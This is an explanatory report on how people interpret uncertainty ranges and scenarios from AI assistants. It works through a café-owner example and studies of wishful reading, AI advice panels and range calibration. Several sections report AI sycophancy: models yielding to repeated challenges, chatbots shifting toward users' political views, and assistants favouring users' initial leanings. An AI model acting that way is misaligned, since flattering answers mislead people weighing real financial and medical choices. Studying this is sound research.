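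The mix of scenarios matters too. If the assistant describes four ways for the café to succeed and one way for it to fail, the same reader will put the chance of success at 80%. Extra detail can also mislead, because it may make a story easier to picture, and so more convincing, while making it less likely. If the office-worker story depends on three independent conditions, each with a 60% chance, the chance of all three is only about 22%.

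AI tools can produce long lists. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, a language model suggested an average of 7.6 possible diagnoses per case to professionals interpreting brain scans. A member of the public would find it much harder to judge which diagnoses were likely.

### When two experts disagree

The simplest list of scenarios is two forecasts that can't both be right. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students in New York three pairs of expert forecasts of how far the sea would rise at Californian ports over 50 years. The experts gave conflicting precise figures in one pair and the same wide range in another, while the third pair mixed the two kinds of uncertainty.

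| Forecasts (inches) | Average best guess | Average width of the range students thought possible | Confidence (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 40 | 25.1 | 21.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 to 40 and 10 to 40 | 25.9 | 23.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 to 25 and 25 to 40 | 25.2 | 20.1 | 4.0 |

The best guesses did not differ significantly. The students who saw the conflicting pair did not split evenly between believing the first expert and believing the second, although that would also have given an average of 25. The published standard errors imply that their guesses had a standard deviation of about 4.8 inches, and an even split would have produced about 15. No more than about one in ten could have adopted 10 or 40, even if all the others had answered exactly 25. Most students compromised, perhaps partly because they could win money for an accurate guess.

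The students also compared the three pairs side by side. They rated the shared range highest and the conflicting figures lowest on seven of eight qualities, including credibility, completeness and likely accuracy. So a list of sharply different forecasts may make a source look worse than a wide range does. However, the students saw two experts contradict each other rather than one assistant describing several possible futures.

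In a second study, with 937 participants drawn mostly from a national online panel, best guesses averaged 2.2 inches below the experts' mean for the shared range and 3.7 inches below it for the conflicting figures. The gap was largest, at 4.8 inches, for mixed pairs in which the narrower forecast was the high one. Some of that gap could come from participants taking the middle of the whole spread from 10 to 40 inches. But that should have pushed guesses above the mean when the narrower forecast was the low one, and they were still 1.3 inches below it.

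Most people would presumably prefer the sea to rise less, so the tilt is compatible with wishful thinking. Benjamin and Budescu suggest other explanations, for example that participants suspected that the higher forecasts were alarmist, or thought very large rises were less likely than small ones. They found no differences by belief in climate change or political identification, although earlier beliefs did matter in Dieckmann and colleagues' studies of ranges. The experts were anonymous, which may have given participants less reason to take sides.

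### When AI advisers disagree

Someone can also get a list by asking several AI systems the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this in a Japanese-language online experiment with 348 people (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw the advice and answered again. The advisers were small statistical models, each right in 70% of cases, and the language model GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

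In the main study, 260 of the participants got advice from one, three or five AIs. The next table shows how often those who initially disagreed with the AI, or with the majority of a panel of five, switched to its answer.

| Task | One AI | Five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
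| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

When the panel split three to two, most people kept their first answer. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and their confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Advice from a panel split four to one did make people more accurate.

Ignoring a narrow majority can be reasonable. If five advisers err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right 70% of the time, because the two dissenters cancel out two of the majority's votes. A narrow majority then deserves as much weight as a single adviser, yet participants switched less often for a narrow majority than for one AI. They may have been right to give it less weight, because the AIs had learned from the same data and probably disagreed most on the hard cases.

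Participants had no evident reason to want a stranger to earn more or less than $50,000. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement lets people keep their existing beliefs, which may or may not match what they want to be true. If the café owner asks five assistants and only two predict a good year while three predict a poor one, she may well still expect a good year, either out of hope or because of her own cost estimates.

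People sometimes favour an adviser that doesn't tell them what they want to hear. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examined AI advice on dilemmas, reports that participants favoured an adviser that argued from the participants' own values but recommended a different decision from the one those values pointed to. One proposed explanation is that people ask for advice partly to consider alternatives. But these participants were choosing what to do, and someone who welcomes a challenge to her choice may be less open to a challenge to her estimate of how much money she will make.

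### Picking from a list of diagnoses

Symptom-checker apps ask people about their symptoms and suggest possible causes. In *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps*, people kept diaries of their use, and some compared the results with their own assumptions. One wrote that it was probably "really just" migraine. Someone interviewed for *That's just Future Medicine* did not accept an app's finding as a diagnosis because it "did not match my feelings". *Exploring Laypersons' Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* describes users who were at a loss when the results differed too much from their own interpretation.

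These remarks fit selective reading, but they also fit confirmation bias, a preference for what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026) discusses this bias in AI-assisted self-diagnosis. The remarks may even reflect good judgment, since "feelings" could mean physical sensations, which the user knows more about than the app does.

Choosing the wrong item from a list doesn't prove that a person's choice was motivated. Suppose an assistant tells a woman with headaches that the cause could be migraine, a sinus infection or a brain tumour. She decides on migraine, and a scan later finds a tumour. Migraine was the more comforting answer, but it is also far more common, so a doctor with the same information might have said the same. She might also have left out an important symptom or misunderstood one of the terms. With a list of eight items, even a random choice would be wrong seven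 times out of eight.

Cases where the most likely diagnosis is unwelcome are more informative. If people pick the most likely diagnosis less often in those cases than in equally difficult cases where it is welcome, ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

### Best, typical and worst cases in medicine

Doctors have developed lists of scenarios for patients who ask how long they will live. *Disarming the guarded prognosis* argues that a single figure such as "6 months" is misleading. It recommends starting from the median survival of similar patients, the time by which half of them have died. About half of patients live between half and double that time. The ranges must be lopsided because a few patients live much longer than the rest.

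Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, tested a web-based tool that turns an oncologist's estimate of median survival into three scenarios. For an estimate of 12 months, the worst case is less than 3 months, the most likely case is 6 to 24 months, and the best case is 36 months or more. Under this method, roughly 10% of patients are expected to fall into the worst case, 50% into the most likely case and 10% into the best case.

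Thirty-three oncologists used the tool with 222 patients, and the scenarios were fairly accurate. About 7% of patients died within the worst-case period, 51% died within the most likely period, and 13% reached the best case. Nearly three in ten fell between scenarios. A patient who thought the three scenarios equally likely would have put the chance of the best case at 33%, about two and a half times the share who reached it.

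Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 91% found the explanation helpful. More found it helpful to hear the best case (92%) than the most likely case (86%) or the worst case (81%). People may value the hopeful scenario most, but that doesn't mean they expect it. The results don't include how long patients expected to live once they had heard the scenarios, or which scenario they remembered. The study had no comparison group, and all the patients had wanted numerical information.

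A cancer patient quoted in *Discussing prognosis and the end of life with patients* shows why hope and belief need separate questions. The oncologist had given no specific time. The patient thought about dying in five months, but also about living for five or fifteen years, and admitted to "hoping against better judgment". The patient evidently knew that the hopeful outcome was not the likely one.

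The Best Case/Worst Case tool relies more on stories. According to *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, clinicians use it to describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes of two treatments. In an intensive-care version, the medical team updates the best and worst cases every day. Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* that teams at eight American trauma centres used it for 1,354 seriously injured older patients.

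Clinicians reported that families recognised a worsening prognosis when they saw the best case decline from day to day. If so, regular updates could limit wishful reading, because even a family that thinks only about the best case has to accept that that case is getting worse. But some clinicians worried that families would treat the best case as a promise. Fritz and colleagues had no access to the families' own accounts, so they could not check either impression.

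The labels initially confused some clinicians, who said the best case was for the family to choose comfort care. The tool uses "best" to mean the most favourable plausible result of the current treatment. An assistant that offers a "best case" for a café would also need to explain whether it means the highest profit or the outcome that would suit the owner best.

Neither study compared the same list with and without a labelled typical case, so patients' approval of the most likely scenario is not evidence that labelling it stops them from favouring the best one.

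### How far a wish could move a reader of scenarios

Without such a test, Caplin and Leahy's formula for wishful beliefs gives a rough prediction. If the wish is as strong as in the earlier table of café forecasts, the formula inflates the probability of a 20,000-euro profit nearly three times as much as that of a 20,000-euro loss, and the probability of a 60,000-euro profit nearly nine times as much.

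| What the owner sees | Chance of more than 30,000 euros without the wish | With the wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The range, read as bell-shaped | 34% | 60% |
| Three scenarios, which she treats as equally likely | 33% | 69% |
| Three scenarios labelled 20%, 60% and 20% | 20% | 47% |

Wishful thinking raises the owner's estimate of her chances by 26 percentage points with the range, 36 with the unlabelled list and 27 with the labelled one. If she signs the lease only when she thinks her chances are better than even, she would sign after reading the range or the unlabelled list, but not after reading the labelled list. Part of the difference arises because the list happens to include a profit of 35,000 euros in the middle scenario.

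These figures assume that people distort lists in the same way as ranges. None of the studies of forecasts, AI panels or prognoses tested this by assigning people a reason to want a particular item. The formula may even understate the problem, because it never reduces the probability of a bad outcome to zero, while an owner who plans around the office workers and forgets the other two stories is acting as if they couldn't happen.

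## What is known about ranges given by AI assistants?

No published study appears to have tested the café owner's situation directly, so nobody knows how much a wide range from an assistant encourages wishful reading. To test it, researchers would vary both the width of the range and the reader's stake in the answer, and check whether people with a stake lean further toward the answer they want when the range is wider.

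Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that models such as GPT-5.1 often answer with a range even if the question doesn't call for one, such as when someone asks for the population of Montreal in 2027. The available research covers parts of what might happen after an assistant gives a range.

### Drivers with their own earnings at stake

The study most like the café case is *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tested a tool for gig drivers rather than a chatbot. In 2023, 51 American drivers who work through apps such as Uber and DoorDash used the tool for up to seven days while doing their normal jobs. It recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn, basing the estimates on what other drivers in the same city had recently earned.

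The researchers compared four versions. The first showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly average with daily ones. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings, so drivers saw roughly an 80% range with a central estimate. The fourth showed the same range but referred to "a driver following this schedule" instead of "you".

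Before they tried the tool, drivers who saw the plain range trusted it more than those who saw the weekly average (4.18 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale). Chen and colleagues had expected the ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. The "a driver" wording removed the plain range's advantage (3.37). By the end of the trial, trust did not differ significantly between versions.

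The interviews are more relevant to selective reading. Four of the seven drivers interviewed had seen a range. Three liked it, and all three said they focused somewhat on the optimistic figure rather than the average. Two of the three also thought the pessimistic figures were too low, a major reason one of them lost trust in the tool. When the interviewer asked, both found it hard to imagine that another driver might have earned that little.

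These drivers could see the average and still focused on the top of the range. But there were only three of them, and they may have had good reasons. All the participants used an app to track their earnings, and people who do that may well earn more than a typical driver. Two of the three also said they used the estimates as goals, and a driver can aim for the top figure without expecting to reach it. The researchers measured trust and reliance rather than how likely drivers thought each figure was, so the study can't show how far drivers leaned toward one end of the range.

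A second study found that users read vague chatbot answers selectively, though the answers were not ranges. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) analysed social media posts and interviewed people who ask chatbots to tell their fortunes. Users wanted reassurance, linked vague predictions to their own experiences, and treated ambiguous answers as practical guidance. The effect on their decisions was modest but consistent. However, the study did not compare vague predictions with precise ones, and someone who wants a fortune told may read the answer less critically than someone who wants a profit forecast.

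### When an assistant sounds unsure

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how confident an AI's answers sounded. They showed 304 Americans 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions. Participants used a slider to show how strongly they believed a statement, read a language model's response, and then set the slider again. Some responses hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some were neutral, and some were emphatic.

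Participants switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, moved towards its position without switching sides in 37.7%, didn't move in 22.1%, and moved away from it in 19.3%.

| Tone of the response | Average movement towards the AI (100-point scale) | Cases in which people moved away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% |

Some participants moved away because they had misunderstood the response. When the researchers used the position that participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Others may have been reasoning well. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim could sensibly drop to 85% when the AI says only that it "might" be true, but the study would record her as moving away from an AI that agreed with her. Hedging made the AI less influential, but the study doesn't show that people used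 the extra freedom to believe what they wanted, because the researchers did not give anyone a reason to prefer one answer.

It also matters whether a warning applies to the whole answer or to part of it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

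Shading on words made people agree with the AI more often. The two kinds of score did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also used web searches and links less to check what they were told. No format reliably improved accuracy. An assistant that gave the café owner separate ranges for rent, wages and sales might therefore seem more thorough and make her less likely to check any of them.

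An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked members of the public to judge whether 15 photographs showed skin cancer. Participants gave a first answer, then saw the suggestion of a model that was right about 12 of the 15. Some saw the model's confidence as a percentage, and others as a frequency, meaning how often it would be right in similar cases. Adjusting the percentages to match the model's real accuracy had no significant benefit on its own. Presenting the adjusted figures as frequencies helped people decide when to rely on the model, and seemed to reduce their tendency to stick with their first answer.

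Participants also made more false alarms than missed diagnoses, and their willingness to follow the model depended on which answer they had given first. Presumably none of them wanted to find cancer, so they were probably being careful. A café partner who accepts the assistant's best guess but refuses to risk losing the flat is being careful in the same way.

### Contradiction, agreement and "I don't know"

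In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested 81 participants for confirmation bias in AI-assisted self-diagnosis. For each of eight descriptions of symptoms, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence, heard a recommendation from an AI voice and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after contradiction. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical.

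An unbiased person could respond in much the same way, although the researchers interpret this as confirmation bias. Suppose a participant is 60% sure of migraine and 20% sure of each of the other two diagnoses. She believes the AI is right 70% of the time and that its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong answers. If the AI also says migraine, her confidence should rise to (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.15), or about 88%. If it says sinus infection, she should switch, because the chances are now 54% for sinus infection and 35% for migraine. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis then falls only slightly, from 60% for migraine to 54% for sinus infection, even though she has fully accepted the contradiction.

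The symptoms were also fictional, so participants had no personal reason to hope for a mild diagnosis.

Some users have no opinion before they ask. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because the AI model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

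In the first experiment, people without AI advice declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for it declined 6%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 but cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. The effect persisted when people saw the advice without asking for it.

In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants asked for advice less often when they had the choice, and did better when advice was available. But they still declined far fewer questions with the AI than without it (7% versus 39% in the last experiment).

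The payments rewarded people for being right, so they gave people no reason to want a particular answer. The AI also gave definite answers rather than ranges. A range might have left more people willing to say they didn't know. Or it might have the same effect as a definite answer, so that an owner who would have admitted she had no idea what a café earns comes away feeling sure of a figure.

### What a conversation adds

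Unlike someone reading a printed forecast, someone using an AI assistant can ask again, insist on a single number, or word the question to favor the answer they hope for.

Du (2025) argues in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* that language models tend to accept the premise of a question, because they generate text that fits what came before. Later answers build on earlier ones. The article offers no new data, but this tendency could affect the owner. If she asks how much she could make once the local office workers discover her café, the question already assumes that they will. Her partner could ask how much new cafés usually lose, and each could then show the other a range that the assistant really gave.

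Repeating the question can have a similar effect, because an assistant may give different figures each time. Suppose, for illustration, that its best guesses average 20,000 euros with a standard deviation of 10,000. If the owner asks five times and keeps the highest answer, that answer will average about 31,600 euros. This is more than the 30,000 she needs, even though she has read every answer correctly.

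She could also keep challenging a figure she dislikes. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how the language model GPT-5.4-mini responds to such pressure. They ran it with different instructions on TruthfulQA, a set of test questions, and repeatedly challenged its answers to push it towards incorrect ones. With no special instructions, the model's final answer was right 59.6% of the time. This rose to 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement, and fell to 8.7% when they told it to put agreement first.

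Those questions had known answers, but the assistant can't look up next year's profit, so it might change its estimate even more easily if the owner said that 20,000 euros sounded low. If it replied with a single higher number, she would no longer have a range that showed she could make a loss.

### When the assistant shifts its answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they need an independent opinion. A model that gives way under pressure is being sycophantic, but sycophancy can also happen without pressure. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, using simulated users who had different political views but never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in identical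 facts.

If assistants adjusted numerical forecasts in the same way, an enthusiastic owner might receive a range of -10,000 to 70,000 euros instead of -20,000 to 60,000. She could then take the centre, 30,000, and conclude that she had an even chance of earning enough. Her lean would be 0 on the range she saw but 0.25 on the range a neutral user would have received, because the bias would come from the assistant's forecast rather than from how she read it.

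Companies may have little incentive to remove this tendency if users reward it. In one of Naveed and Fain's two user studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, which was again given different instructions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions (3.73 versus 4.26). The instructions affected the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked its tone rather than its willingness to disagree. Ratings did not rise significantly when the researchers made the ordinary version more sycophantic.

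A larger experiment suggests that sycophancy may do less harm than these results imply. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30 that included investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it.

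Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy in tasks that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the AI supplying enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the chats to push participants further apart.

A more sycophantic version of the AI removed most of the benefit, but it didn't leave people significantly further apart than no chat did. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, this suggests that users prefer about as much agreement as ordinary models provide.

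This is good news for the café owner, with some reservations. The participants had only just formed their leanings and were deciding about tasks a researcher had given them, while she has wanted a café for years and can continue the conversation until she gets an answer she likes. The experiment also didn't vary how precise the AI's forecasts were, so the AI's arguments may have helped where a range alone would not.

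### Ranges that are too narrow

Models tend to give ranges that are too narrow for their stated confidence, although a wide range may encourage wishful reading. Three tests compared the models' ranges with their stated confidence.

| Test | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, 11 models | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 9% to 44% |
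| *LLMs are Overconfident*, average of several models | 99% | 65% |

Qin and Andriushchenko's test most resembles ordinary forecasting. It had 1,000 questions about figures in the news, and the models could search older articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since may have come closer to 90%.

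Models adjust to difficulty to some extent. All the models in Qin and Andriushchenko's test tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence varied too little with task difficulty. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that extra reasoning made ranges wider without improving their calibration on average, but in Qin and Andriushchenko's test it raised the coverage of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 65% to 73%.

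Suppose the assistant's range of -20,000 to 60,000 euros is one of these overconfident ranges, and its 90% ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time. If the distribution is still bell-shaped and centred on 20,000 euros, its standard deviation is about 34,800 euros instead of 24,300.

| First-year result (euros) | If coverage is 90% | If coverage is 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A loss of more than 20,000 | 5% | 12.5% |
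| Any loss | 21% | 28% |
| Profit above 30,000 | 34% | 39% |
| Profit above 60,000 | 5% | 12.5% |

In this case, the partner's worry about losing more than 20,000 euros is much more reasonable than the range suggests. The owner's 60,000 is also more plausible, though still unlikely. A reader who accepted the stated range would underestimate both possibilities.

Developers can correct overconfident ranges with conformal prediction, which checks a model's estimates against known answers and adjusts new ranges so that they contain the true answer as often as intended. This raised coverage to the intended 99% in *LLMs are Overconfident* and to nearly the intended level in most of the tests in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. But the method requires a record of similar questions with known answers, which may not exist for a question about a single café.

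The correction could also lead a hopeful reader to a higher estimate. A true 90% range for the café would run from about -37,000 to 77,000 euros. If the owner's lean stayed at 0.2, her best guess would rise from 28,000 to about 31,400, and she would sign the lease. The more accurate range would then lead to a worse decision, unless it came with something that limited how she could read it.

Qin and Andriushchenko also used a score that penalises both width and misses, to avoid rewarding models just for giving wide ranges. The basic score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower is better. The assistant's range scores 80,000 whether the café makes 20,000 euros or breaks even. The consultant's range of 15,000 to 25,000 scores 10,000 in the first case and 10,000 + 20 × 15,000 = 310,000 in the second. A forecaster gets the best average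 score by giving a range that matches what they believe.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a guide for situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

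The café answer could satisfy the first of these values but fall short on the second. The assistant truthfully tells the owner that it is unsure, but its answer doesn't help her much to decide whether to sign the lease.

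## Does adding a central estimate or the shape of the distribution help?

The assistant told the café owner only that her profit would be "between -20,000 and 60,000 euros". It could also have given its best guess, the probability that her profit would fall in that range, a narrower range inside the first one, or a picture of the whole forecast. Or it could have dropped the range and given a single number. Each option rules out some readings that a bare range permits, and we can work out which ones. There is much less research on whether people with a stake in the answer then read it more soberly.

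### A best guess

Suppose the assistant adds that its median estimate is 20,000 euros, so the owner is as likely to earn more than that as less. She needs 30,000 and will sign the lease only if her chance of earning that much is better than even. Because 30,000 is above the median, that chance can't be more than 50%, whatever she imagines about the rest of the distribution, so she could sign only by rejecting the forecast.

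A central estimate helps only if the assistant says what kind it is, such as a mean or a median. A café with a 75% chance of making about 33,300 euros and a 25% chance of losing 20,000 has an average profit of about 20,000, yet it would probably reach her target. A median also leaves her some room for selective reading if she is willing to sign with a 40% chance of reaching the target, because a median below the target doesn't show whether the chance is above or below 40%.

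The evidence is mixed on whether a best guess restrains selective reading. In Dieckmann's studies, it led more lay readers to treat values near the middle of the range as more likely, and Kuhn's environmentally minded readers did not perceive a greater risk when a best estimate came with a caveat. But half of the Oregon residents agreed that the highest cancer figure was correct even though the message gave a most likely one, and the gig drivers focused on the optimistic figure even though they could also see the average. None of these researchers randomly gave some readers a stake in the answer and then added or removed the best guess.

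A best guess may also protect trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) showed about 1,200 people different versions of a news report on British unemployment. People who read that it had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the figure about as much as people who saw 116,000 alone. People who read only that it had fallen by "between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure about half a point less on a seven-point scale. But the best guess can't be the whole explanation, because "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust, even though it gives the same best guess and range as the first version.

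Sometimes experts can't agree on a best guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had this problem with climate sensitivity, which is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its 2007 report gave a best estimate of about 3 degrees. Its 2013 report gave a "likely" range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees but no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. Its 2021 report again gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5.

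Someone who favoured 2 degrees could cite the 2013 range without misrepresenting it. In the 2021 report, 2 degrees was at the bottom of the very likely range and a degree below the best estimate. The panel had also narrowed its range, so we can't tell how much the best estimate alone would have restrained such a reader. The newer figures show why readers shouldn't have to work out the best estimate themselves. The middle of the very likely range is 3.5 degrees, half a degree above the panel's estimate.

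Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range of probabilities always implies a single estimate when it is used to choose between courses of action, so a source can't really avoid giving a best guess. They discuss the range that the American president received when his advisers debated the intelligence on Abbottabad, the Pakistani town where Osama bin Laden was hiding. If the assistant put the owner's chance of passing 30,000 euros at "20% to 48%", she would still have to act as if it were a single number, and with no reason to favour either end, that number would be 34%. On this view, the 2013 panel left readers to choose a best estimate when they were less qualified to do so.

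The argument applies to ranges of probabilities. A range of profits still adds information, because its width affects how likely the café is to lose money.

### How policymakers react to precision

Details about precision help only if readers take them into account. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested whether people who use evidence in their work do so. The analysis covers 378 policymakers, aid staff and researchers. Vivalt and Coville surveyed 162 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, and recruited others by video call and at the two banks' headquarters.

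Participants considered programmes that give families cash or provide school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They spread probability over the possible effects on enrolment, which showed both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw invented results from two studies and spread their probability again. The results included one that was either two percentage points better or two points worse than the participant had expected, chosen at random. The researchers also randomly showed narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

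Vivalt and Coville compared participants with a sound reasoner, who gives precise results more weight than imprecise ones, and found two biases. The first was a preference for good news. The odds that a participant moved more than halfway towards the new results were about twice as high when the results were better than expected. Good and bad surprises were equally large, so their size can't explain the difference.

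The second was variance neglect, or reacting too little to how precise an estimate is. Participants treated wide and narrow intervals too much alike. The evidence for this is noisier, since only one of the three direct comparisons between wide and narrow intervals was statistically significant. Participants' answers also varied a great deal, and only 55% fell between ignoring the new results and adopting them completely.

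To show how the biases could add up, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six new studies. This person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a sound reasoner with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The person would also be too sure, with a 95% range for the true effect that is 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the groups did not differ significantly in bias, so research training doesn't seem to protect much against it.

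Participants took some account of width. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. They gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less when the results had wide intervals, and 7.1 percentage points more when the estimated effects were one point higher.

Variance neglect is a different error from selective reading and could even counteract it in the café example. For the two honest readers described earlier, the correct weight for the wide range was only 14%. If they treat the range as half as wide as it is, they give it a weight of 40%. The owner's estimate then drops to 31,900 euros instead of 37,100, and the partner's rises to 8,100 instead of 2,900. Both estimates are then closer to the assistant's central estimate than the forecast justifies.

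In another experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling a range around an unemployment figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. This complicates the theory that wider ranges encourage more wishful reading, since a reader who barely notices the width may not notice the extra freedom to interpret it. Teigen's participants did react to width, but they saw a wide and a narrow forecast of the same lava flow together. Someone who asks an assistant a question usually sees one range, with nothing to compare it to.

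### Percentages, inner ranges and sample sizes

The assistant could say that its range has a 90% chance of containing the result. The owner would then know that the result could fall outside the range, but she would know little more about where it is likely to fall within it. If 5% of the probability lies beyond each end, her chance of passing 30,000 euros could still be anything from 5% to 95%.

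Many people also misunderstand such percentages. Vivalt and Coville ran a further experiment with 877 online participants, who could spend tokens to see a study's results before making a guess that might win them a bonus. A 95% interval 5.26 percentage points wide and a 99% interval 6.92 points wide describe the same precision, because an interval has to be wider to contain the true value more often. Participants offered 22.4 tokens for the first and 24.0 for the second. They offered more for the 99% version at all seven levels of precision, perhaps because they thought 99% was better than 95%.

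Readers learn much more from two ranges, one inside the other. The assistant could give its 50% range, about 3,600 to 36,400 euros, alongside the 90% one. Readers could then work out that 25% of the probability lies above 36,400, which rules out the end-heavy reading's 29% chance of passing 50,000. Even someone who spreads the probability evenly within each section would put the chance of passing 30,000 at about 35%, close to the correct 34%.

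Vivalt and Coville tested something similar with a question about temperature at the start of their main survey. Some participants saw a point estimate with a confidence interval, and others also saw the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the distribution. Adding the interquartile range moved people about 8 percentage points further towards the new information, though this estimate is imprecise. They don't claim that the larger movement was more correct. For the owner who starts at 40,000 euros, the same increase in the weight she gives new information would lower her final estimate from about 37,100 to 35,500, and she would still sign the lease.

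In the token experiment, participants reacted more to precision when they saw how many people a study had included instead of a confidence interval.

| How participants learned about precision | Tokens for the most precise study | Tokens for the least precise study | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 | 17.4 | 5.0 |
| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |
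| What a sound reasoner would pay | 39.8 | 4.9 | 34.9 |

Sample sizes more than doubled the response, but only to about a third of what it should have been. The participants were choosing how much to pay for information, and nobody had given them a reason to hope for a particular result.

Another problem with citing sample sizes is that a large sample makes the estimate of the average more precise, but the café owner wants to know about one café. The average is what matters when a government asks whether school meals raise enrolment. If profits vary between cafés with a standard deviation of 24,300 euros, the average from 25 cafés has a standard error of about 4,900 euros, and the average from 2,500 has one of about 490. Even with the larger sample, her own 90% range would extend about 40,000 euros each way, so "based on 2,500 cafés" might make her more confident than she should be. The assistant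 could reasonably mention the sample to show how good its evidence is, as long as it keeps the range.

### Pictures

A density curve shows the whole forecast as a hill, with its peak over the most likely profit. A quantile dotplot divides the hill into dots of equal probability, so people can count dots instead of judging areas. With 20 dots for the café, each dot represents a 5% chance. Four dots lie below zero and seven lie above 30,000 euros, including one above 60,000.

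A graph of the distribution leaves little doubt about what the source believes, and a graph of the correct distribution weakened motivated readings in Dieckmann's studies. People can still misread pictures, as Savelli and Joslyn found with temperature brackets. They can also read them correctly and still be influenced by their preferences.

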